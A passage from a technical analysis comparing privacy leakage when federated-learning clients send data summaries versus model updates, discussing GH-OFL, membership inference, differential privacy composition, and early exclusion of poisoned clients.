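Turazza and colleagues argue that sending data summaries reveals less about private data than sending model updates. In GH-OFL, their Gaussian-head system, clients send counts, sums and products of embeddings once, and the server builds a classifier from the totals. The server never sees a gradient or watches a model change, and it can't adjust its requests from round to round. The statistics are also coarse, and many different datasets would produce the same ones.

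They caution that moments can still leak private data when there are few examples or when the statistics are very detailed, such as a separate covariance for each class. These detailed statistics are sometimes the most useful. On deliberately corrupted CIFAR-100 images, using class covariances gave 64.3% accuracy, compared with 40.1% for the best method without them.

The main text supports the privacy claim by reasoning alone, without running an attack. Some of the reasoning is sound, since PROLIN showed that a server can learn about individual clients by combining many securely aggregated totals, and a system with only one total avoids this. But although many datasets share the same moments, this mainly protects against reconstruction, not membership inference.

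GH-OFL clients can also multiply their embeddings by a shared random matrix, which Turazza and colleagues say "scrambles" the coordinates. The matrix is public, so an attacker can apply it to a candidate image too. The multiplication still helps somewhat because it shortens the embeddings. Shortening them from 768 numbers to 256, the length in their text experiments, would reduce the ideal attack's advantage against the exact mean of a 45-image class from 0.96 to about 0.77.

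The comparison also favours GH-OFL because secure aggregation protects the moments but not the updates. A fair comparison would use it for both or neither.

### Replacing updates and adding to them

If each client sends either summaries or updates, and neither is protected, exact means of large classes probably leak less than updates. For a class of 1,000, even the ideal attack on a mean catches 7% of members at a 1% false positive rate, while the FedMIA attack on updates caught about two-thirds of members at 0.1% on CIFAR-100. For a class of 45, the comparison is less clear, because the ideal attack catches anywhere from 10% to 96% of members, depending on how many directions of the embedding are useful. Adding covariances would make the summaries leak more.

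Replacing updates sometimes lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one version of GH-OFL reached 86.05% however unevenly the researchers divided the data. Fifty rounds of federated averaging reached 77.42% when clients had very uneven classes and 91.52% when the classes were more balanced. On photographs of house numbers, GH-OFL reached only 62.16%, while federated averaging reached 78.79% to 92.13%. The frozen encoder was trained on photographs of objects, which may be poor training for recognizing digits.

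If clients send summaries for vetting and then send updates as well, as in FedEDAuth, any leakage from the summaries adds to the leakage from the updates, even if the summaries leak less.

Suppose a membership attack on a client's class mean has an advantage of 0.40, as for a typical image in a class of 45 with 50 useful directions, and an attack on the client's updates is equally strong. If the errors of the two attacks are independent and follow bell curves, their leakage scores add, and the combined advantage is about 0.54. Under differential privacy, the $\varepsilon$ values also add, so a summary with $\varepsilon = 1$ followed by updates with a total $\varepsilon$ of 2 gives a weaker overall guarantee of $\varepsilon = 3$.

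The lookup attack is already almost perfect with a full list of embeddings, so the updates can reveal little more about membership. FedEDAuth keeps the embeddings and the updates on separate servers, but this exposes the client to two organisations instead of one.

A separate summary makes more sense when secure aggregation hides the updates. The server then can't run SafeFL or SURA, and a noisy class mean or a proof about the data might be its only way to check individual clients before training. A client that sends a summary but keeps its updates hidden might even reveal less overall than one that sends no summary but lets the server inspect its model in every round.

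### Excluding a client before training starts

SafeFL can't use its synthetic images until round 25 or 30, and until then the server has only simple clustering to keep out poisoned models. Any that get through during that period also influence the synthetic images that the server will use for the rest of training. A system that trains for fewer than 25 rounds can't use this method.

SURA can start in the first round, but it has to catch a malicious client again in every round. If rounds are independent, a detection rate of 95.2% per round gives a less than 1% chance of stopping the same client in all 100 rounds. If an early check catches a poisoned client, the server can exclude it before it affects any round and never has to send it the shared model.
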